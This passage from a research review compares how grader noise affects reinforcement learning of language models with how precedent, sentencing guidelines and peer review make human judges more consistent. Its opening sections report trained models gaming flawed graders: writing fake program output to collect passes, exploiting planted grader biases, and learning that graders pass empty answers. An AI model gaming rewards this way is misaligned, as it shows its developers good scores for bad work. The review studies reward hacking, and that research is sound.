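The same percentage of noise also means different things in the two experiments. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 30 percent. If the answer key lists that particular wrong answer, no right answers pass and half of the wrong ones do, so *J* is −0.5 for this question. If half of all questions have such keys and the other half have correct ones, 50 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong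 answers pass, so *J* is +0.25 overall. Inverting half of all grades at random makes *J* zero. With half the key wrong, Zhu and Kang's modified training methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, whereas inverting 50 percent of grades at random lowered the score by 30 points in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. The tasks and scores differ, but persistent error is evidently not always worse than resampled error at the same nominal rate.

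Training on wrong keys can reinforce mistakes that a model already makes, which random flips do not do. The wrong answers in this experiment came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it already tended to give them. It earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong key than on the correct one, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this reinforcement a "confirmation bias loop".

All these results are harder to interpret because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. According to *Checking the Checkers*, completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a common mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test before, since it could reproduce 54.6 percent of the problems after reading the first 60 percent of their text. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce only 3.8 percent.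 A gain after training on noisy grades may therefore have little to do with the grades.

### Random and repeated errors in the same experiment

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the disagreement between the two papers to the type of error, with random flips in one and wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes in the other. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests this idea most directly, using long sums with decimals. The researchers could check every answer exactly, so they knew which errors they had added. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 new sums.

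| Error added to the grader | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains a common opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
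| Passes any answer that contains a word linked to computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3 scored 13.5 points lower when the grader failed half of the right answers. Repeatedly passing wrong answers did far more harm. When the opening word triggered these passes, the models still did most of the arithmetic correctly but stopped improving, because nearly every answer already earned full reward. When the word linked to code triggered them, the models stopped solving the sums and instead wrote what looked like a program with made-up output.

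The researchers then had the grader pass wrong answers containing the code-related word only some of the time. At 80 percent, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. When the word always earns a pass, right and wrong answers that contain it both score 1. When it earns a pass half the time, a wrong answer containing it scores 0.5 on average, so a right answer still scores higher.

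Making the error less reliable also makes it rarer, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that repetition was the problem. But a grader that passed a random half of all wrong answers made far more mistakes at the start and did little damage. In another comparison, a grader that accepted answers slightly off in only one direction gave worse results than one that accepted them in both directions, especially for OLMo3, even though it covered half the range. Neither the initial error rate nor *J* predicts such outcomes.

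Repeated errors do not always harm training, however. When the grader failed every right answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so a model can learn to avoid wrongful fails and still give correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a model that did not learn to exploit wrongful passes. Incomplete tests passed some faulty programs, and this raised training rewards by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

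The distinction between resampled and persistent error therefore explains much, but not all, of the conflict. The greatest danger is a wrongful pass that the model can get reliably. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys allowed such passes because the model was already giving those answers before training. Plesner and colleagues' random inversions did not, because they had no pattern for the model to learn.

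### Why high scores are often too high

Even random errors affect which answers look best. Suppose eight answers all deserve a 7, and the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about what Yagubyan measured for repeated scores. The highest of the eight scores will average about 7.9. The top-scoring answer therefore tends to be one that the grader has overrated.

The effect is smaller when the answers differ in quality. If their quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring answer will be about 1.22 points better than average, but its score will be about 1.66 points above average, so the grader has overrated it by about 0.44. Picking it is still worthwhile, since even a perfect grader would find an answer only 1.42 points better than average. Grading it again would usually lower its score if the grader makes a new random error each time, but not if it repeats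 the same one.

GRPO uses all the answers in a group, but it gives the largest positive advantages to those with the highest scores, so it also favours overrated answers. If the errors are random, the effects of these answers tend to cancel out over many groups because the answers have nothing else in common. When the errors are persistent, the overrated answers share a feature, and training makes that feature more common, as with the confident bad answers described earlier.

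*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this drift for a grader that never changes and never fails a correct answer. Training increases the share of answers that pass, but some of those answers are wrong. If 60 percent of answers pass and 10 percent of the passes are wrong, 54 percent of all answers are correct. If training then raises the pass rate to 70 percent but 30 percent of the passes are wrong, the average reward goes up while the share of correct answers falls to 49 percent.

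Two mechanisms determine whether wrong answers become a larger share of the answers that pass. First, wrongly passed answers contribute to each training step in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also affect wrongly passed answers, in a way that depends on what these have in common with correct ones. If those changes favour wrongly passed answers over correct ones, their share grows faster, but changes that make wrongly passed answers less likely relative to correct ones can stop or reverse the growth.

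Moya and colleagues also prove that the grader's verdicts alone can't reveal the problem, because the record of a training run would look the same if every answer that passed had been correct. More verdicts from the same grader don't help, so someone has to check some of the answers in another way. In their experiments, correcting the training with such checks led to fewer wrong answers passing and more correct answers.

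In training on decimal sums, the amount of checking needed varied. When learning had stalled because of the opening word or the tolerance for near misses, using a perfect grader on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore it. To prevent the collapse caused by the code-related word, the researchers had to use the perfect grader on every second step.

### Drift in training with model graders

The clearest evidence of drift with a real model grader comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three more capable models from different companies judged answers to a fixed set of test questions by the same criteria.

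Before training, the weak grader disagreed with the majority of this panel on 17 percent of the medical criteria and 24 percent of the scientific ones. The strong grader disagreed on 8 percent of each. Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what share of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent for medicine and from 63 to 75 percent for science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

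Random errors alone could make this share rise, without any drift. A noisy grader will always mark some unmet criteria as newly met, and these errors make up a larger share once the model stops improving and real gains become rarer. But random errors at a constant rate would not keep pushing the average reward up. The weak grader's rewards kept rising after the panel's levelled off, which suggests that the model was producing more of the answers that this grader overrated. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader improved until the end.

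The weak grader made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but both made similar kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point required. The mix of errors hardly changed during training.

It also could not correct a flaw in the criteria. Capable graders using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one. But when asked without the rubric which answer was better overall, they preferred the untrained model on 78 percent of questions, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

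Models vary in how quickly they find a grader's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave graders eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, training with a pass-or-fail model grader collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned that the grader passed empty answers. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer who did only one run might have seen no problem.

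A grader's accuracy before training gives some indication of whether training with it will improve a model. In one set of experiments, graders that were right at most 81 percent of the time left models worse than they started, while those that were right at least 92 percent of the time improved them. But a grader's accuracy can change as the answers it grades change. One grader that worked without an answer key rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. If it passed correct answers from both equally often, its *J* would be 0.51 lower for the strong models.

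### One sentence and many thousands of grades

A defendant usually gets one sentence from one judge, so there are no later decisions to offset a mistake. In the main experiment by Plesner and colleagues, each training step used 768 graded answers, so the first 260 steps used about 200,000. A wrong grade doesn't harm the answer that receives it, and correct grades on later steps can offset a wrongful fail.

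In training, a model can also try thousands of answers on the same grader and vary almost anything about them, and the training program reinforces whatever earns a higher grade. A defendant can't test defences on a judge this way. Lawyers can learn a judge's habits over a career, but they see far fewer decisions, and the facts of each case limit what they can argue.

Averaging over many grades helps less for behaviour that rarely comes up. Suppose a grader is wrong 45 percent of the time in each direction, so that *J* is only 0.1. Over 1,000 good and 1,000 bad answers, more good answers than bad will almost certainly pass. Over ten of each, more bad answers than good will pass about a quarter of the time. Averaging also helps little when a developer uses a grader once to choose between two finished models and the test has only a few questions.

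## Whether guidelines, precedent and review make human adjudicators more consistent

Courts can't average out noise over thousands of decisions, as a training run can, so legal systems try to get different judges to reach the same decision. They do this mainly by requiring judges to follow earlier decisions or written guidelines, and sometimes by having someone else review their decisions.

### How precedent works

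*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a simple model of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. The model treats a case as a list of factors, each of which favours one side. An earlier decision binds a later case that is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that the later case has every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor that favours the loser.

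Suppose a company sues a rival for stealing a trade secret. The company's case is stronger if it took security measures or if the rival used deception to get the secret, and weaker if the company had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In the first such case to reach the courts, the company had taken security measures but also disclosed the secret, and it won. The table shows what that decision means for some later cases.

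| Factors in the later case | Compared with the first case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, disclosure and deception | Stronger for the company | Company must win |
| Security measures only | Stronger for the company | Company must win |
| Disclosure and deception | Stronger in one way, weaker in another | Judge is free to decide |
| Disclosure only | Weaker for the company | Judge is free to decide |

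Three factors can occur in eight combinations. The first decision settles the four in which the company took security measures and leaves the other four open.

A court's stated reason can make its decision bind more cases. Suppose the first case had also involved deception, but the court said that the security measures alone outweighed the disclosure. A later case without deception would be weaker for the company, so the simple model would leave the judge free to rule either way. Under a second model by Horty, the judge must respect the court's ranking of the two factors, so the company must win.

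Real cases contain many more facts, and a judge can use a new one to distinguish the earlier case. Suppose the first court ruled for a company that had disclosed its secrets, and announced that a company wins if it took security measures. In a later case, anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. The later court may narrow the rule to exclude such products, because the first company would still have won. It may not exclude companies that disclosed their secrets, because the first company would then have lost. Two judges who accept the same precedent can still disagree about whether a new fact matters, so precedent does not remove all noise.

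Precedent can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose the first decision was wrong because the law shouldn't protect a secret that its owner has disclosed. Later judges must repeat the mistake whenever a company took security measures but disclosed its secret, and a noise audit wouldn't detect it because the judges would all agree.

Binding precedent can make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose each judge independently has a 70 percent chance of deciding a certain kind of case correctly. Without precedent, 30 percent of decisions are wrong on average, and two judges disagree 42 percent of the time. If the first decision binds everyone, the disagreement disappears, but there is a 30 percent chance that every decision will be wrong. The expected error rate is still 30 percent.

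The risk is lower if several judges set the precedent together. If their errors are independent, the majority of three such judges is wrong about 22 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 8 percent. This is a reason to let appeal courts, which usually sit in panels, set binding precedents.

Higher courts can also correct a precedent by overruling it. Di Florio and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, the Supreme Court may depart from its own decisions, but the Court of Appeal generally may not. The roughly 170 county courts set no binding precedent, so if two of them read a rule differently, they can keep doing so until someone appeals.

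Overruling also settles conflicts between precedents. Suppose a second court wrongly ignores the first trade secret decision and rules for the rival in a case with all three factors. The next judge with such a case has one precedent for each side. Di Florio and colleagues formalise the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Applying it makes the law consistent again, but the surviving decision may not be the better one.

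### Experiments with judges

The theory assumes that judges follow precedents they might not have chosen themselves. Spamann and Klöhn tested this with 32 US federal judges in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). Each judge had 55 minutes to decide a general's appeal, which was based on a real war crimes case. The general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the only legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes even though he had not directed his support specifically at them.

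Half of the judges received a precedent that favoured the general, and half received one that favoured the prosecution. The researchers also varied the defendant. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes one version as a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and the other as a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

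The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, according to Spamann and Klöhn.

This result is weaker evidence against an effect of precedent than it may seem. With 16 judges in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 35 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 20 or 25 points. The precedents were also weak. One defined the crime in a passage that was not essential to its outcome. The other concerned an officer who belonged to the same organisation as the people who committed the crimes, so judges had a ground for distinguishing it. Posner and Saran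 add that the precedents were persuasive, not binding, and that remorse might have some legal relevance as evidence of the defendant's intent.

A stronger precedent had a clear effect in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the same appeal to 48 judges from Zhejiang province. Some received one of the two weak precedents, and ten received a strong one, the tribunal's actual decision to acquit the real general, with the names and some facts changed. Judges upheld the conviction in 86 and 82 percent of cases with the weak precedents and in 40 percent with the strong one.

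Most of that change came from judges whose case had the sympathetic defendant. With the weak precedent, 15 of 19 upheld his conviction, but with the strong one, only 1 of 6 did. For the unsympathetic defendant, 17 of 19 upheld the conviction with the weak precedent and 3 of 4 with the strong one. Perhaps judges follow a precedent more readily when they favor the outcome it supports, but the groups are too small to establish that.

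A precedent can also change judges' decisions without making them agree more. At the rates Liu and colleagues found, two judges given the precedent that weakly favoured the prosecution would disagree about 24 percent of the time, while two given the strong precedent would disagree 48 percent of the time. Most judges were inclined to convict, and the strong precedent persuaded only some of them to acquit. They would all have agreed if everyone had followed it, but only about half did, which left them more divided than the judges given the weak precedent.

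The Chinese experiment was part of a larger project, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Across all the countries, the effect of precedent was "barely detectable". The best estimate was smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics, and the data ruled out precedent having a much larger effect than those characteristics. Judges from common-law countries, where precedent is officially binding, did not respond differently from the others.

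All these judges were working with unfamiliar international law. Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more familiar problem in *Law Matters*. They gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident, in which the judges had to choose which state's law applied. Half were supposed to use a clear rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half were supposed to use an open-ended standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

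Judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard, according to a later summary of Klerman and Spamann. Frankel would have expected a difference in this direction, but with so few judges it is only weak evidence that rules constrain more. Even the clear rule left a lot of disagreement. If each judge has a 77 percent chance of following it, two judges will reach different results about 35 percent of the time. According to the researchers' own account, which Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to apply the older rule instead.

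Sympathy had no detectable effect in the accident case, so the 45-point gap in the war crimes case may not be typical of judges' work. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes appeal to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* Unlike the judges, the students were influenced by the precedent and not by sympathy. Studies that use students may therefore overstate how much precedent constrains judges.

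Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed this research and called the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak". They also noted that few experiments have tested it directly. The effect may be weak because judges in the experiments did not face the appeal and public reversal that a real trial judge can expect after ignoring a binding precedent.

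### The federal sentencing guidelines

The US federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987 as binding rules, and the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. This change lets us compare sentencing under strong and weaker enforcement.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) studied the first change by comparing the average sentences of judges whose courts assigned cases more or less at random. The expected difference between two judges fell from 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The finding is more persuasive because Kate Stith had co-written the best-known book against the guidelines.

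The same figures imply that the average sentence rose by about six months, from about 29 to about 35, while the gap between two judges' averages shrank by one month. Other changes, such as new drug laws, account for part of the increase in sentences.

The study also compared the terms that judges announced rather than the time that prisoners served. Before the guidelines, many prisoners left early on parole, but Congress abolished it for people sentenced under the new system. If prisoners served 60 percent of their terms before the change and 85 percent afterwards, the gap in time served would have grown from 2.9 to 3.3 months, even though the gap in announced terms shrank.

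Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, found a similar decline when they measured how much of the variation in sentences the judge accounted for. That share fell from 2.32 percent in 1984 and 1985 to 1.24 percent in 1994 and 1995. Both figures are far below the 21 percent that Clancy and colleagues attributed to judges' overall severity. Real caseloads range from minor frauds to major drug conspiracies, so differences between cases account for much more of the variation than they did in a survey about two crimes.

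Both studies measured only level noise. The guidelines may have reduced pattern noise more, because they set the weight every judge should give to a gun or a previous conviction, but caseload averages can't show whether they did.

The second change began with *United States v. Booker* in 2005, when the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. In 2007 the court weakened the guidelines further. In *Gall*, it told appeal courts to defer to trial judges who sentenced outside the recommended range, and in *Kimbrough*, it let judges reject the range because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

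Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced from 2000 to 2009 to their judges. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, such a judge added 5.3 months. (The version that Yang published in 2014 covers almost 400,000 defendants.)

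If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the expected difference between two judges is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so these results can be compared with the earlier ones.

| Period | Guidelines | Expected difference between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | 4.9 months |
| 1988–93 | Binding | 3.9 months |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Binding | 2.9 months |
| After *Kimbrough* and *Gall* | Advisory | 6.0 months |

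The first two rows come from Anderson and colleagues and the last two from Yang. The studies used different methods and courts, so small differences between the two pairs mean little. But each study found a smaller gap when the guidelines were fully binding. Some other change in the courts could explain a single before-and-after difference, but it is less likely to explain a gap that narrowed when the rules became binding and widened when they stopped being binding.

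Research on ten judges in Boston suggests how the gap widened. As Yang recounts, Ryan Scott found in 2010 that some of them went below the recommended range about 16 percent of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others now did so in as many as 53 percent of cases. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the sentences of lenient and harsh judges differed by more than two years on average. As with the strong precedent in China, much of the disagreement was between those who followed the guidance and those who didn't.

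Differences between judges kept growing for more than a decade. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges with their colleagues in 30 cities over three periods after *Booker*. The average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge rose from 18.2 to 23.7 and then to 27.6 on the commission's scale, and 25 of the 30 cities had a net increase. That gap depends heavily on one or two unusual judges, but the standard deviation also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3, with most of the increase before 2011.

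None of these comparisons addresses the objection that binding guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors. If every judge in a courthouse receives cases from the same mix of prosecutors, differences between prosecutors affect all the judges' average sentences in the same way. A study could then find that judges had become more alike while defendants' sentences still depended on who had charged them. Yang found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum sentences was a prominent source of disparity. Charging an offence that carries a five-year minimum can change a sentence by far more than the few months that typically separate two judges.

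Most federal trial judges prefer the advisory system. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 percent said it best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the binding version. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also see the facts that a guideline leaves out.

### Peer review and quality review

Adjudicators can also become more consistent by comparing their work. In 2017 the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho published a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. Half of the inspectors took part in peer review for about four months. They visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs disagreed in 60 percent of visits.

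Ho then compared the inspections that the two groups carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than the others and appeared to vary less among themselves. The increase suggests that inspectors had shared a habit of overlooking violations, which agreement between them would not have revealed. It doesn't prove that every additional violation was genuine.

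Review by a separate office had less effect at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for veterans' benefits. The board randomly selected a small sample of draft decisions for review before issuing them, so Ho and other researchers could compare reviewed decisions with similar unreviewed ones. In 2019 they reported that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a higher court overturned the decision.

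The difference may come from what the reviewers compared. An inspector in Seattle saw how a colleague had judged the same kitchen. A reviewer who reads only one decision can notice a missing document or a misapplied rule, but may approve either of two opposite decisions if each is well argued. Such a reviewer would have had difficulty detecting the influence of the defendant's character on the judges in the war crimes experiment, because their written reasons never mentioned it.

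Another proposal, from Nguyen's *Judges on the Benchmark*, is to tell judges regularly how their sentences compare with those of their peers in similar cases. This would cost little and leave judges free to depart from the norm, but Nguyen does not test whether it would change their sentencing. If it did, judges would move towards their peers' average, which might itself be too harsh or too lenient.

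### The price of agreement

Peer review takes a lot of staff time if every case needs a second person. If inspectors spend one day in five on joint visits, the department completes about a tenth fewer inspections. Ho's trial suggests that a department need not continue joint visits forever, because the effect of peer review carried over to inspections that people did alone. That carryover doesn't establish how long the effect would last without further joint visits.

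Courts could also make sentences more consistent by having several randomly chosen judges each propose a sentence and imposing the average. With two judges, the standard deviation that Yang measured under the advisory guidelines would fall from 5.3 months to 3.7. Matching the 2.6 months under binding guidelines would take four judges per defendant. Averaging would also reduce pattern and occasion noise, and each judge could still consider everything about the case, but few courts have enough judges to do this.

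Guidelines reduce level noise by a similar amount with only one judge, and precedent adds little work because courts have to decide the earlier cases anyway. Both save work by applying one decision to many cases. If that decision is wrong, every judge who follows it makes the same mistake, whereas four judges who decide independently may make different ones.

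## Whether past decisions and interpretive rules make model graders more consistent

AI developers can guide a grader much as courts guide judges, by adding text to its instructions. The text may explain how to read a rule, describe past cases and their outcomes, or list what a good answer to a particular question contains.

Past decisions and interpretive rules can make graders agree with one another, agree with people, or give correct verdicts, which are three different things. Suppose ten answers to a maths problem are all wrong, but people pass five of them because they are well written. Two graders that pass all ten agree with each other every time and with people half the time, but all their verdicts are wrong.

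### Telling graders how to read a rule

To measure agreement between graders, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from a constitution published by Anthropic. They asked five open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Google whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

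The most disputed rule required that an answer "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The five models split on 94 percent of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. These figures imply that they split three to two in about 53 percent of conversations and four to one in about 41 percent. Two models picked at random would then disagree about 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if each model decided by coin toss.

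Suppose, for example, that a user asks for a pasta recipe. A grader that reads the rule literally will fail the recipe because the recipe doesn't recognise any right, but a grader that looks to the rule's purpose will pass it because it doesn't discriminate against anyone.

He and colleagues then tested twelve instructions on how to read a rule, giving all five models the same one each time. Most were based on canons that US courts use. Two were general: keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, or do what best serves the rule's purpose. The other ten were narrower. Under one, for example, a rule does not cover anything it does not mention, and under another, every word must add something to the meaning. To save computing power, the researchers tested only the five most disputed rules, on 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy.

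| What the answer must do | No instruction | Most effective instruction | Least effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

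Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule. The instruction that every word must add something did best overall, lowering the average entropy over the five rules from 0.67 to 0.52. Telling every model to read literally barely helped with the equality rule, leaving its entropy at 0.79.

Some of the improvement may not come from legal interpretation. One canon holds that a term has the same meaning each time it appears. The equality rule is a single sentence that hardly repeats a word, so this canon should help little, but the instruction to apply it still lowered the rule's entropy from 0.81 to 0.67. The longer prompts also included a warning that many rules are ambiguous, which the standard prompt lacked. The experiment had no control that paired this warning with an irrelevant instruction, which would have separated the effect of the warning from that of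 the canon.

An instruction can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule on humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions added more disagreement to the average conversation the models had agreed on than they removed from the average one they had disputed. Total disagreement still fell because the models had initially disputed 86 percent of the conversations.

### Rewriting the rule

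He and colleagues also automated the legal remedy of amending an unclear rule. A small model received a rule and three conversations where its meaning was disputed, and proposed ten new versions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then applied each version to a set of difficult conversations, once with each of the twelve reading instructions. The program kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01 or it had run ten rounds.

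This procedure rewards only agreement, and it sometimes changed what a rule meant. One original rule was to minimise long-term risks for humanity, but the rewritten version required every answer to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Seven people compared the old and new rules, and a majority thought the meaning had been preserved in only one of the five.

A second method trained the small model with GRPO, basing 80 percent of the reward on agreement and 20 percent on similarity to the original wording. When the researchers trained one model on all five rules, most human reviewers thought each rewritten rule had kept its meaning. The best rewrites that passed this review lowered the entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on conversations not used in the rewriting.

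These reductions are much larger than those from reading instructions, but they are in a different kind of disagreement. The reading instructions reduced disagreement among five models, while the rewriting experiment compared twelve readings by a single model. A rule can produce much of one kind of disagreement and little of the other. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, but Qwen2.5-32B gave nearly the same verdicts on it whichever reading instruction it received. Conversely, two of the five rules chosen for rewriting were among those on which different models disagreed least. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that rewriting would make different graders agree.

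Low entropy can also mean that a rule no longer distinguishes between answers. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A pasta recipe satisfies the new rule, though it arguably breaks the old one. If nearly every answer passes, graders will agree, but a model trained on their grades will learn almost nothing. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author wanted.

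### Deciding by past cases

Past decisions can convey a standard that nobody has managed to write down. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested this on five tasks where the right decision depends on a community's habits. Three were to predict whether moderators of a particular Reddit forum would keep or remove a comment. The other two were to predict how toxic a post would seem, on a scale from 1 to 5, to people who had been targets of toxic posts and to people who had only seen them.

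Their method has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A program converts each case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the fifteen past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** The model reads each past case separately and says whether it is relevant.
3. **Decide.** The program adopts the most common outcome among the relevant cases. If there is a tie, the closest case decides.

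The past cases are binding because the model never gives its own verdict. In the comparison condition, the same model read either the forum's published rules or a list of signs of toxicity, then made its own decision. Past cases raised accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, which used a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the gain of 10.6 points could have been due to chance.

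The model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from around the start of 2024, far behind current models. A newer model might apply written rules better and so gain less from past cases, but it still couldn't infer the moderators' unwritten habits through reasoning alone.

Chen and Zhang also had people follow the procedure, which let them test whether binding mattered. Participants marked the relevant cases and then gave their own verdict. When the program took the verdict from the marked cases, accuracy was 16.0 to 23.3 points higher than with written rules in the same four tasks. When the participants' own verdicts counted, accuracy showed no detectable gain in those tasks. In the fifth task, only the participants' own verdicts beat the written rules. The samples were small, with one forum's result resting on ten comments. Chen and Zhang didn't make this comparison for the model because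 the fifteen cases wouldn't all fit into one prompt.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with people. The correct answer for a comment was whatever the moderators had done, and for a post it was the group's average rating. If the moderators habitually removed harmless jokes, a grader that removed them too would count as accurate.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Many systems give a model past cases and a written policy, and the model makes the final decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a decision depends on the facts of the past cases and how much on their recorded outcomes.

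In one example, a guest asks for a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three past cases that were nearly identical to the request. Some were weaker claims, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and others were stronger, such as a flat with no running water.

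| Past cases shown | Recorded outcome | Refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 of 6 runs |
| Three weaker claims | Denied | 0 of 6 |
| Three weaker claims | Approved | 6 of 6 |
| Three weaker claims | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Three stronger claims | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

The model was consistent with every set of past cases, but its answer depended on which set it was given. A reviewer would not have noticed this from the model's explanations. Those that Yao and colleagues quote refer only to the policy, calling the hot water a non-functioning amenity in one condition and a minor inconvenience in another.

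The full experiment used 65 requests under the policies of nine companies and agencies. The requests were chosen because DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied each one. Changing the three recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The table compares seven models. The middle column gives the effect of changing the recorded outcomes, and the last column gives the effect of replacing weaker claims with stronger ones when no outcomes are shown.

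| Model | Recorded outcomes: deny to approve | Facts: weaker to stronger claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 points | −23.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detectable) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detectable) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detectable) | −27.2 |

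On average, the largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, showed no detectable shift towards the recorded outcomes. In a variation of the test, Sol moved slightly away from them. But an average near zero can result from changes in opposite directions. In the same variation, "approve" outcomes raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

The facts influenced every model. Seeing strong claims made the models less willing to approve the new one, the opposite of what a designer might expect. The comparison may have exposed what the new claim lacked, or the strong claims may have raised the models' standard for approval. The experiment's results fit either explanation. Yao and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that models rated documents as less relevant after reading highly relevant ones.

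Courts have a better way to treat such a difference. In Horty's model of precedent, a past win binds only later cases that are at least as strong. If one guest won a refund for a flat with no running water, a later judge is therefore still free to grant or refuse a refund to a guest who gets ten minutes of hot water. The models tended to treat the earlier case's greater strength as a reason to refuse.

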